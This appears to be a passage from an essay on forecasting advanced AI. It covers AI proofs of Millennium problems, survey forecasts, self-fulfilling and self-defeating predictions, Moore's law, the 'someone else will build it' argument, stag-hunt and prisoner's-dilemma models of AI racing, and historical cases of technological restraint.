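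The Clay Institute states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, two of which say that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives it. OpenAI proved those two, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University relied heavily on AI to prove that a flow can break down with no outside force.

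On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is another of the seven problems. An internal AI model had generated the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run the proof through several independent checkers. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects mathematicians to need some time to work out the proof's ideas.

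The panel's 60% for 2040 now looks cautious, but its 20% for 2030 looks much too low. The rules for resolving the question are part of the explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI has already solved two problems.

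The same could happen in 2030, since the institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. A panellist who said 20% would then have a Brier score of 0.04 and Mayland 0.16, even though he was closer to the truth about AI. If the institute recognises either proof in time, the scores will be 0.64 and 0.36. Some people, however, gave low forecasts for reasons unrelated to the rules. They argued that language models cannot produce deep new ideas, or that solving such a problem would take an entirely new kind of AI.

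The panellists also disagreed about how much to trust an interested party. Many who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis's claim that DeepMind and its partners were close to solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the claim or dismissed it as corporate talk. For Mayland, the biggest single factor was whether to take Hassabis seriously. The president of the Clay Institute, who had no AI to sell, said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis named the wrong company and missed the date by about two months, and the president's assessment proved wrong within fifteen months.

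Inside knowledge did not help much either. OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September 2026, a week before announcing the proof. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, although the attempt produced a new partial result.

It is less clear how much of the Navier–Stokes proof to credit to AI alone. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions helped to improve its models. This matters for stricter forecasts such as Metaculus'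 *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI "operating independently" to solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from an early group of 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### LEAP's scenario question and its 2026 update

LEAP's organisers initially misdescribed one of its most widely repeated numbers. In the first round, in 2025, they asked experts what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the best match for AI at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the organisers reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

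A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Write π for a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid, *s* for the share who would choose "rapid" if it were, and *f* for the share who would choose it anyway if it were not. The expected share is

π*s* + (1 − π)*f*.

An expected share of 23% implies a probability of about 21% if nearly everyone will recognise rapid progress when they see it (*s* = 90%, *f* = 5%), but only 7.5% if the panel will disagree about what has happened (*s* = 60%, *f* = 20%). The reported figure could therefore have been roughly right or three times too high.

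After critics, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out the problem, the organisers corrected their wording. They also changed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement that had helped to spread the figure. But the original version had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it in December as a 23% chance, comparing the experts with industry leaders who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The experts may have been even more sceptical of those leaders than the comparison suggested.

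In the spring of 2026 the organisers asked about AGI again, this time asking directly for a probability. They defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, someone who held exactly these views would reach even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

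Both groups had also come to expect a larger impact from AI by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved more and ended up closer to the experts, as would be expected if they had learned from underestimating AI in 2022.

A short-term forecast from the same survey was nearly met within weeks. The evaluation group METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

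### Benchmark scores and ordinary work

Forecasters can be right about test scores and still wrong about how useful AI will be. In Epoch AI's November 2026 study, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard expected of an employee and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Despite these averages, neither model could simply have taken over a task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

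One research group's work is a narrow sample of the economy, and it may be harder for AI than most office work. But the gap the group found is consistent with a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts. Patel thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful only at the slower pace that people with long timelines predict.

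The revenue figures count against him, since customers paid far more for AI in 2025 than even believers in rapid progress expected. Both findings could be right, because a business may pay for a cheap draft that an employee then has to correct. Such sales can grow very fast without putting many people out of work, so they are poor evidence for Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. That forecast will come true only if AI does whole jobs and employers reorganise around it. The forecast period has more than three years left.

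### Accuracy and preventability

None of these results tests the claim that nobody can stop AI, because the forecasters expected governments to mostly let development continue, and governments largely did.

The two imaginary forecasters from the start of the discussion both put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90%, but they disagree about whether governments could prevent it. If AGI arrives by then, both have a Brier score of 0.01. Even a perfect record would not show which of them understood what governments can do. For the same reason, Altman's correct prediction of "novel insights" does not make him more credible when he calls the future of AI unstoppable, and Musk's missed deadline is not evidence that people can stop it.

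To test a belief about prevention, a forecaster would have to say what will happen under a particular policy, and a government would have to adopt that policy. "If the United States and China cap the computing power used for training in 2027, no system will meet LEAP's definition of AGI before 2035" is a clear forecast, but nobody can score it unless the two countries adopt the cap. Smaller claims are easier to check. A developer who believes regulation only moves AI abroad could predict how many laboratories will leave a state after it passes an audit law, and by when. A campaigner who believes export controls work could predict how far behind the targeted countries will fall.

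## How a prediction can help bring about what it predicts

Predictions about human affairs can change what happens, unlike an astronomer's prediction of when Halley's comet will return. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the bank cannot repay them all at once, and within two days it fails. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

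In Merton's strict sense, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false, and people make it true by acting on it. In one of his examples, two countries believe war between them is "inevitable", and each arms itself against the other's preparations until the expectation of war helps to cause one. A prediction about AI need not start out false to count as self-fulfilling, as long as it comes true partly because people believed it.

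Showing that a belief caused the outcome is often hard. Merton's best evidence comes from American trade unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many could find work only by replacing strikers. In industries where the unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Nobody can make as clear a comparison for AI, because we can't observe what would have happened if investors had never expected AGI.

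### The feedback in numbers

Suppose a respected forecaster announces that AGI will arrive by 2035. Investors who believe the forecast give AI companies more money to spend on chips, electricity and staff. Students choose to study AI. Legislators who think AGI is coming whatever they do may not try to prevent it. The forecast therefore makes AGI by 2035 more likely, unless people ignore it or their responses make no difference.

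Write *p* for the probability that people in general give to AGI by 2035, and *f*(*p*) for the true probability once they have acted on that belief. A forecast confirms itself only where

*f*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose the true probability of AGI is *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the probability people assign to it. AGI then has a 20% chance if nobody expects it and an 80% chance if everyone is certain of it. Only a forecast of 50% would be accurate if everyone believed it. If a forecaster announces 90% and everyone believes it, the true probability rises to 74%, well above 50% but still below the forecast. If people notice the gap and lower their belief to 74%, the true probability falls to about 64%, and further corrections bring it back towards 50%.

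Feedback also magnifies the effect of real news on the forecast. If a technical advance raises the probability of the predicted outcome by four percentage points, whatever people believe, the self-confirming forecast rises by ten points, from 50% to 60%.

Belief matters even more if AGI requires a minimum amount of investment. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of being built when people put the probability below 50%, and a 90% chance when they put it at 50% or above. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would then be correct if everyone believed it, so whoever sets expectations chooses between the two. Investors can create a threshold like this because each has a break-even belief below which they will not buy. A forecaster who persuaded everyone of either number would be perfectly calibrated, and their record would not show that the other outcome had been possible.

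Someone who claims that nobody can stop AI must accept that the probability of its arrival does not depend on what people believe, since nothing they do would make a difference. An executive therefore cannot consistently tell legislators that AI is unstoppable and tell investors that it will fail without their money.

### Can a public forecast be accurate?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it wrong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used a model of a commodity's price to show that a published forecast can still be correct, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls that year. Both proofs assume that the outcome stays within limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. If *f*(*p*) is the outcome when a forecast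 of *p* is published, and both range from 0% to 100%, the graph of *f*(*p*) is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right. It must touch the diagonal where *f*(*p*) = *p* at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct.

Proving that an accurate forecast exists does not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know every relationship in the model, including how far the public will believe the announcement. The proof also fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) imagines an event whose true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, although a forecaster who chooses at random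 between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Even when an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster may score better by announcing something else. In the example with one self-confirming forecast, the expected Brier score is

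0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

The expected score is 0.25 for the honest forecast of 50%, about 0.22 for a forecast of 90%, and 0.20 for a forecast of 100%. Lower scores are better, so the only forecast that matches the true probability scores worst. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that forecasters gain points both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. This temptation exists only for people with enough influence to change the outcome, which might include a famous chief executive but not an anonymous survey respondent.

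### Moore's law

Sociologists have studied how this feedback works in laboratories and industries. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. Co-author Harro van Lente describes how promises turn into requirements once engineers and their funders accept that a technology will reach some level, because anyone who fails to work towards it then seems to be falling behind.

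Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that the industry had kept pace by 1975, when Moore, by then at Intel, slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Over ten years, the slower rate gives a 32-fold increase instead of a thousandfold one.

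Moore's law went from a forecast to a plan because no single company makes everything that a new generation of chips requires. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that Intel left much long-range research to others, and that chip makers came to depend on equipment suppliers, universities and government-funded laboratories whose work they could not fully see. A company designing a machine to print circuits had to know years ahead how small those circuits would be. Moore's law gave everyone the same target, and from the 1990s the industry wrote it into shared roadmaps. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore himself as saying that it had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

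It is less clear how much the forecast sped up improvements in chips. The trend began before Moore described it, and competing firms would have wanted smaller, cheaper components anyway. Moore had to slow his forecast in 1975, so expectations alone did not set the pace. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy but denies that any of it was inevitable, and credits engineers' hard work and ingenuity and free-market incentives. The forecast probably helped most by getting separate companies ready at the same time. Their engineers also knew how to keep shrinking the components.

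The same industry expected too much of clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel launched the Pentium 4 in 2000 and hoped that its basic design would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. The chips became so hot that Intel stopped at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and turned to putting several processors on one chip. Intel had plenty of money, skilled engineers and customers who wanted faster chips, but no practical way to remove the heat.

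Expectations have the most influence before a product exists. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that new ventures depend on promises to sustain investment until they can demonstrate practical value. Until then, investors also have little evidence that could correct an exaggerated promise. Brown describes the result in biotechnology as cycles of hype and disappointment in quick succession.

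### What belief can buy for AI

Belief in AI can pay for chips, power stations, data and staff, but it cannot make an unsound method work. Suppose AGI by 2035 requires both a sound method and enough resources. Let *m* be the chance that the method works if developers have the resources, and let the chance that they get the resources be 0.3 + 0.7*p*. Then

*f*(*p*) = *m*(0.3 + 0.7*p*).

The self-confirming forecast is about 85% if *m* is 95%, but about 23% if *m* is 50%. In the second case, even universal certainty could not raise the true probability above 50%. Investors who are equally willing to pay in both cases would therefore get very different results.

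This is a simplification, because money also lets developers try more methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. A company can buy more computing power directly, but to get better algorithms it has to hire researchers and pay for experiments that may fail.

*AI 2027* prompted a debate over how long belief can sustain investment in AI. Anton Leicht, who expects AI progress to slow as the technology spreads, argued that technology companies are gambling on predictions and will need successful products to justify ever larger investments. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for long enough, because they expect the decisive stage to last only about a year. They noted that Safe Superintelligence, which had never made a product, was valued at $30 billion.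 The valuation shows that belief can raise a great deal of money without sales, but not that the company has a method that works. Leicht's objection would be much stronger if the decisive stage took ten years.

The effect of optimism also depends on how investors respond to one another. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. A company that builds a data centre because its rivals are building them is a tracker and adds to the boom. A company that holds back because it expects rivals to build too many is a hermit and dampens the boom. The chips and power stations built during a boom remain after investors lose confidence.

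### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction can also defeat itself, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". If enough drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another route, the road stays clear.

Suppose that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 60% if nobody expects one, and that belief in the danger leads people to take precautions, so that

*f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

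If a forecaster privately works out the 60% probability and persuades everyone of it, the true probability falls to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% would make itself accurate. Announcing 90% would cut the danger to 15%, so a campaigner who cares more about safety than accuracy has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people stop believing the campaign.

A successful warning tends to look mistaken afterwards, because people see that nothing happened and cannot see what would have happened without it. Suppose people are warned of a 60% chance of catastrophe, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the warning was sound or that there was never any danger. If the warning was sound, precautions reduce the chance of catastrophe to 30%. When no catastrophe occurs, the listener should lower the probability that the warning was sound from 50% to about 41%. A listener who forgets the precautions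 would use 60% instead of 30%, and would lower that probability to about 29%.

The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it can be to judge a warning in hindsight. Programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The lack of disasters does not show whether they were right, since the repairs were supposed to prevent them. Countries that did much less also had few serious failures, which is better evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired.

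### Did "AI 2027" speed up the race?

*AI 2027* is a warning, but critics fear it could help bring about what it warns against. In the scenario, published in April 2025, Chinese leaders respond to the race for AGI by nationalising AI research, and later steal an American company's model. One of its two endings is human extinction. Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, argued in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the scenario made events seem "basically inevitable" and gave readers little idea of how to change them. She also said that enough hype can make a predicted trend come true, and gave the example of venture capitalists who invest heavily in a fashionable idea, which then wins the market because of their investment.

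The scenario also has AGI arriving earlier than the median forecast of Kokotajlo and colleagues. They explain that they told the most likely story and left out shocks that were each less likely than not. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Any of them could delay AGI, which is why their median was later. Readers who remembered only the year in the title would have expected AGI sooner than Kokotajlo and colleagues did.

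The authors wrote in a footnote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events they predicted would not happen. According to Reboot, Kokotajlo told Huang that he did not expect to influence events much. He also said that policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading, and that a broad public debate was better than trying to persuade a few powerful people. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence and asked why the team had not waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

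The scenario could help bring about what it predicts even if its authors mean well, just as Merton's depositors ruined their bank without intending to. Their claim to have little influence is also questionable, because a scenario that can persuade the public to demand restraint can also persuade a government to race. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and team members gave a talk at OpenAI.

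However, the leaders of the main AI companies were already predicting AGI within five years, so the scenario probably did little to shorten their timelines. It could do more to change the minds of legislators and the public, who might respond by supporting either restraint or a race. If it had been withheld, investors would still have heard similar dates from executives, and people who could restrain the companies might have been less informed than the people funding them. Huang's example of harm was a friend in AI safety who felt discouraged by the scenario. That harm is real, but it is not evidence that anyone built AI faster.

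Fifteen months later, in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its position is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. If the proposal succeeds, the scenario will have helped to prevent the events it described, and its dates will look badly wrong.

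## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Proposals to slow AI down, such as the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, usually meet the replaceability argument, which is that if one developer or country holds back, another will build it anyway. Companies make this argument about their competitors, governments about rival states, and researchers about whoever would take their jobs. It depends only on enough capable people being willing to go ahead, whereas Kurzweil's case for inevitability depends on a law of technological progress.

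### The premises

For a single developer, the argument has four premises:

1. If we do not build advanced AI, a rival will.
2. The rival will build it about as soon as we would have.
3. The rival's AI will be no better for the world than ours.
4. Our building it does not make rivals build it, or build it faster.

If all four are true, holding back does no good. If the rival's AI would be worse than ours, holding back does harm.

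Amodei defends the stronger conclusion. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he added that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

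American officials make the argument about China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so governments should develop ways to slow down together.

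A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated Anthropic's position with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

However, the company gains the full 20 points only if it is sure to finish first and its presence does not make the race more dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that it finishes first, and *d* the number of percentage points by which its participation lowers everyone's chance of success, for instance by hurrying them. The chance of a good outcome is 60% if the company leaves and

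60 + 20*a* − *d*

percent if it stays. With a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the company improves matters only if *d* is below about 7. A careful company could therefore do harm by joining the race even if its own AI would be much safer than anyone else's.

Amodei accepts the argument only in part. He believes safe AI is possible, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Someone who fully accepted replaceability would continue even then, as long as their rivals were more reckless.

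### Where the argument can fail

The feared rival may not exist. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. But the German army had given up on building a bomb in 1942. When this became clear to the Allies in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, though almost all his colleagues stayed. Their success then helped create a real rival, since Stalin turned a small Soviet programme into an urgent one after Hiroshima.

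AI companies have real rivals, but those rivals may be slower. Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart, and usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader stopped, a competitor would take its place within months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would need up to a year to reach the same point, and perhaps longer, because they would have no new American models to learn from. One way they learn from these models is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The commenter who supplied the 80% and 60% figures thinks American companies have made distillation much harder and that Chinese developers are starting to fall behind as a result.

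Bessent also thinks that Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has more time to be careful than talk of a close race suggests. He could reply that it has this time only because it kept developing AI quickly and restricted exports.

A rival may also build something different. Thierry (2026), who studies the role of scientists in the climate movement, gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers said for years that no workable alternative existed, then found one once a ban was on the way. Demand for refrigerators was certain to continue, but manufacturers could meet it without CFCs. Similarly, strong demand for software that diagnoses illness or writes code does not guarantee that someone will build a system able to design its own successors.

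Finally, a developer who cites its rivals as a reason to build may be part of the reason they are racing. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and that Anthropic could encourage good practices from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully than from first place.

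### Can one person make a difference?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He separated two excuses that people often confuse: that their contribution is too small to matter, and that someone else would do the same thing if they didn't.

Glover used a thought experiment to challenge the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In a village, a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's whole lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now every bandit can say that he did nobody any noticeable harm. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for his share of the harm, even if no villager could notice one missing bean.

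The same reasoning applies to AI researchers. If 5,000 of them together bring AGI forward by five years, each accounts for almost nine hours on average. Nobody would notice a difference of nine hours, but it would affect everyone on Earth, for better or worse.

Dividing up the harm does not answer the argument that someone else would do it anyway. If another bandit would have taken the same bean, refusing to take it leaves nobody with more to eat. Glover accepted this and rejected an absolute duty to avoid taking part in harm whatever the consequences. But he also counted side effects, which can be large. When a researcher resigns from an AI company, someone almost as good usually fills the job, but Coxon's resignation gave his warning an enormous audience.

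The argument can be true of each company without being true of all of them together. If ten companies can build AGI, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing, because nine would remain. But the ten could still prevent AGI by all withdrawing.

### The two-developer game

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much a developer values each outcome, counting money, safety and anything else it cares about. These values are the same for both developers.

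| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer a world where neither builds, but a developer who holds back alone gets the worst result. If *h* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*h* on average, and building is worth

3*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h*.

Holding back is better when *h* is above 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag if they cooperate but are tempted to chase a hare alone.

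In a stag hunt, belief in inevitability can decide the result. A developer who thinks the rival is certain to build sets *h* to zero and builds. If both think so, each gets 1 instead of 4. Each can then cite the other's decision as proof of having been right, even though the belief came true only because both held it.

The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust them all to hold back. Suppose holding back gives a developer a payoff of 4 only if every rival also holds back. With six independent rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 53%, and holding back is still the better choice. With seven, the chance falls to 48%, and building becomes the better choice. Limiting the number of organisations that can afford to build frontier AI therefore makes restraint easier.

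Now suppose the lone builder gets 5 instead of 3. Building is then worth

5*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 4*h*,

which is always one more than holding back, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance no longer helps, because a developer who is certain that the rival will hold back has all the more to gain from building alone. An enforceable agreement does help. If building carries a penalty worth more than 1, both developers do better by holding back, even if they do not trust each other at all.

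### Which game AI resembles

The answer depends partly on how dangerous developers think AI is. Suppose a lone builder gets 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control, and the chance of losing control is *r*. Building alone is then worth 5(1 − *r*), which is less than the 4 it would get if everyone held back when *r* is above 20%. Amodei's estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity, 10% to 25%, includes this threshold. A catastrophe is surely worse than losing the race, so a smaller risk would be enough to make building alone the worse outcome. An executive who sees little danger may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while a competitor who sees more is in a stag hunt.

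Public calls for joint restraint don't show which game the callers are playing, because in both games everyone prefers joint restraint to a race. A better test would be what each developer would do if it were certain that all the others had stopped. A government that wants supremacy would presumably build. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety but also to keep the export controls that preserve the American lead, which suggests that he values both coordination and the lead.

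Verification could turn the prisoner's dilemma into something close to the stag hunt. Suppose two developers agree to hold back, and each has a 50% chance of catching the other cheating early enough to start building too. A developer that cheats then gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3. The honest developer gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. An agreement could therefore work even if inspections miss half of all cheating.

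Verification looks feasible within one country. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could make its companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation".

Limits on AI development are harder to verify between countries. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run looks from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. Inspectors could count advanced chips, which only a few companies make, but they would struggle to detect a better algorithm.

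Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out a strategy for when it is unclear what game the two countries are playing. The United States would pause AI research to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The pause risks little while it is shorter than the American lead, but a lead of 6 to 12 months is a short time in which to negotiate a treaty.

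### Technologies that people held back

Thierry lists several technologies that people once called unstoppable and later stopped or confined to a small role. Six of them are relevant to the replaceability argument.

| Technology | Who held back | Main reasons | How long | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes between organisms) | Molecular biologists | Fear of creating dangerous microbes | About seven months from July 1974, then strict rules | Small field with little yet to sell |
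| Human reproductive cloning | Dozens of governments and mainstream scientists | Danger to the child, moral objections | Since the late 1990s | Little profit or military value |
| Blinding laser weapons | China, the United States and other powers | Cruelty | Since 1995 | Minor weapon with substitutes |
| Supersonic airliners | United States | Cost and noise | Funding cut in 1971; overland ban from 1973, now easing | Small market |
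| Genetically modified crops | European governments and consumers | Distrust, possible environmental harm | Since the late 1990s | Refusing countries could still import |
| Nuclear weapons | Most states able to build them | Treaties, alliances, foreign pressure | Since the 1960s | Need scarce materials that inspectors can measure |

The supersonic airliner is a good test of this argument because the United States had a real rival. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced an American programme, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde, the British and French design. Congress cancelled the American project in 1971, but Britain and France went ahead with theirs. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003, so the United States lost very little by stopping.

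The biologists' moratorium most resembles current proposals to slow AI. The scientists closest to the technology stopped some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed the work. Nobody overtook them because their main competitors had stopped too. But an AI company that paused for as long would lose more than the few months of publications a biologist gave up in 1974, because it would still owe its suppliers billions of dollars.

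Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops shows that two rich regions can use the same technology very differently for decades. It is better evidence that countries can choose how to use AI than that they can prevent its development. European farmers grow few of these crops but feed their animals imported modified soya. A country could keep AI out of its courts and schools while other countries developed it, but that would not protect it from a disaster that began abroad.

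Nuclear weapons come closest to AI in what rivals think is at stake. They have spread to far fewer countries than Kennedy feared, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Restraint limited how many countries had the weapons, but it did not prevent their invention or stop the nuclear powers from accumulating about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Advanced chips may be a bottleneck for AI, as enriched uranium is for bombs. However, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades.

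Thierry chose cases in which restraint worked, and Barnett and colleagues mostly chose cases in which it failed. Neither list shows how often serious attempts at restraint succeed. Both leave out technologies abandoned so early that hardly anyone remembers them.

### Restraint that failed

In 1899 the European powers agreed at The Hague not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, which arguably kept to the letter of the agreement, and Britain used gas five months later. Both sides thought they might gain a quick advantage, and neither could risk being the only one without gas.

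Biological weapons are a stronger warning about agreements without verification. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that held back on AI while a rival secretly built superintelligence might have no such protection.

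Small groups can also break a norm that nearly everyone else respects. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that this was too dangerous. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the norm largely held. One determined team could afford the equipment he used. Frontier AI costs far too much for such a team today, but as costs fall, more groups will be able to break a norm against building it.

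These failures support part of what Barnett and colleagues claim. Restraint is fragile when a cheat can gain a large advantage before anyone reacts, and advanced AI may offer such an advantage. But the gas and biological weapons agreements were also badly designed, so their failures are grounds for demanding inspections as well as for pessimism.

### The US-China talks of 2026

China is the rival that American developers and officials mention most often, so its willingness to cooperate matters a lot. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs, but analysts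 thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

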